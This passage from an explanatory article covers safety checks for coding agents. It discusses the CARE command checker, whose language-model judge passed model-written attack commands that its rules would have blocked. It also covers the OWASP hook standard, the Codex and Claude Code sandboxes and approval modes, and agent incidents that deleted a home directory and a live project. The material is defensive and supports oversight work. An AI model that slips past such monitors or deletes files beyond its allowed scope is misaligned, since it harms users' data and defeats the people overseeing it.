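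CARE also did less well on 600 commands that a model wrote when asked to carry out attacks. With no check, 74.83% of them ran successfully in a test container. CARE reduced this to 52.50%, and its fixed rules alone to 37.33%. The language model judge allowed commands that the rules would have blocked, perhaps because the same model had written them. A company that worries more about attacks than about interruptions might therefore do better without the judge.

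Most of the dangerous commands in the main test came from collections of attack techniques, so the results are weaker evidence about honest mistakes, such as deleting the wrong project folder. CARE also examines one command at a time, and harm can build up over several commands that look harmless separately.

#### A common interface for checks

A check like CARE needs a hook, a place in the agent's software where it can stop a command. Agent products have different hooks, so a company that uses several products may have to connect the same policy to each separately.

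OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* defines how agent platforms should provide hooks and how safety policies can use them, so that one policy works with several platforms. In September 2026, OWASP announced that the standard had been donated to its project on generative AI. The standard could make checks easier to install and replace, but it doesn't improve the checks themselves. Its benefit also depends on how many agent makers adopt it.

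### Sandboxes on a developer's machine

A sandbox limits what a command can reach, so nobody has to predict what the command will do. A hosted code interpreter runs the program on another computer, but a coding agent's sandbox has to let the agent work on the developer's real project.

#### Codex

By default, Codex can read files, change files in a chosen workspace and run local commands, but it has no network access. It must request approval from the user or from Auto-review before going beyond those limits, as it would to run the `rsync` command, which needs the network. OpenAI also offers a read-only mode, in which Codex can't change files.

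Users can loosen these limits by adding exceptions to a settings file, or remove both the sandbox and the approvals by choosing Full Access mode. The model may still decline a harmful action in that mode because of its training, but nothing on the computer enforces the refusal.

#### Claude Code

Claude Code relies more on reviewing actions. Anthropic describes its built-in sandbox as one way to avoid constant prompts. Another is a mode that skips all permission checks, which Anthropic calls unsafe in most situations. Anthropic launched auto mode as a safer alternative, but *Auto mode for Claude Code* still recommended isolated environments.

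Users can limit file and network access in the sandbox, but the settings are easy to misread. Yan, a security researcher who compared them with the official documentation in August 2026, found that a list of allowed websites blocks other sites only if the user also turns on a strict setting or an administrator locks the list. Another setting hides chosen password files from commands in the sandbox. A third adds folders that the agent may use, and Yan at first mistook it for a restriction.

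#### What a sandbox would have stopped

A sandbox that allowed changes only in the project folder would probably have prevented the August 2026 deletion of a developer's home directory, because the faulty script tried to delete files outside any project. A sandbox that let the agent write only to the mirror would probably also have protected the live project in September, because the operating system resolves a junction to its actual location even when the script following it does not.

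A sandbox must let an agent change the project it is working on, so the agent can also delete that project's files, and separate backups are still necessary. Blocking the network does not protect a production database if the user then approves a connection to it. In that case, the limits on the database account matter more.

Anthropic calls sandboxes safe but "high-maintenance". Someone has to configure each new ability, and any task that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. Trębacz and colleagues add that many blocked actions are mundane, which tempts people to switch to Full Access. A strict sandbox can therefore leave users less protected than a looser one they would have kept using.

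### Which decisions to leave to a person

Fewer interruptions save time, though it is hard to say how much. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans submit about 25% more code changes than others. These users may have been more productive before they adopted auto mode, and the number of code changes doesn't measure their quality.

The strongest arrangement in the published results is a sandbox for routine work, with a model reviewing actions that would go outside it. In OpenAI's example, the sandbox handled 93% of the actions without any review, and people had to answer three questions instead of 720. With so few questions, a person has time to look up what the prompt doesn't show. However, the reviewing model's mistakes go through without anyone seeing them, so it should be allowed to approve only actions that somebody can undo.

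People also seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections probably concern the software's design rather than its safety, but they show that people read the plans. The developer at the shop could approve a plan that names the folder, the server and the time of the release, instead of judging the `rsync` command among fifty others. For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.
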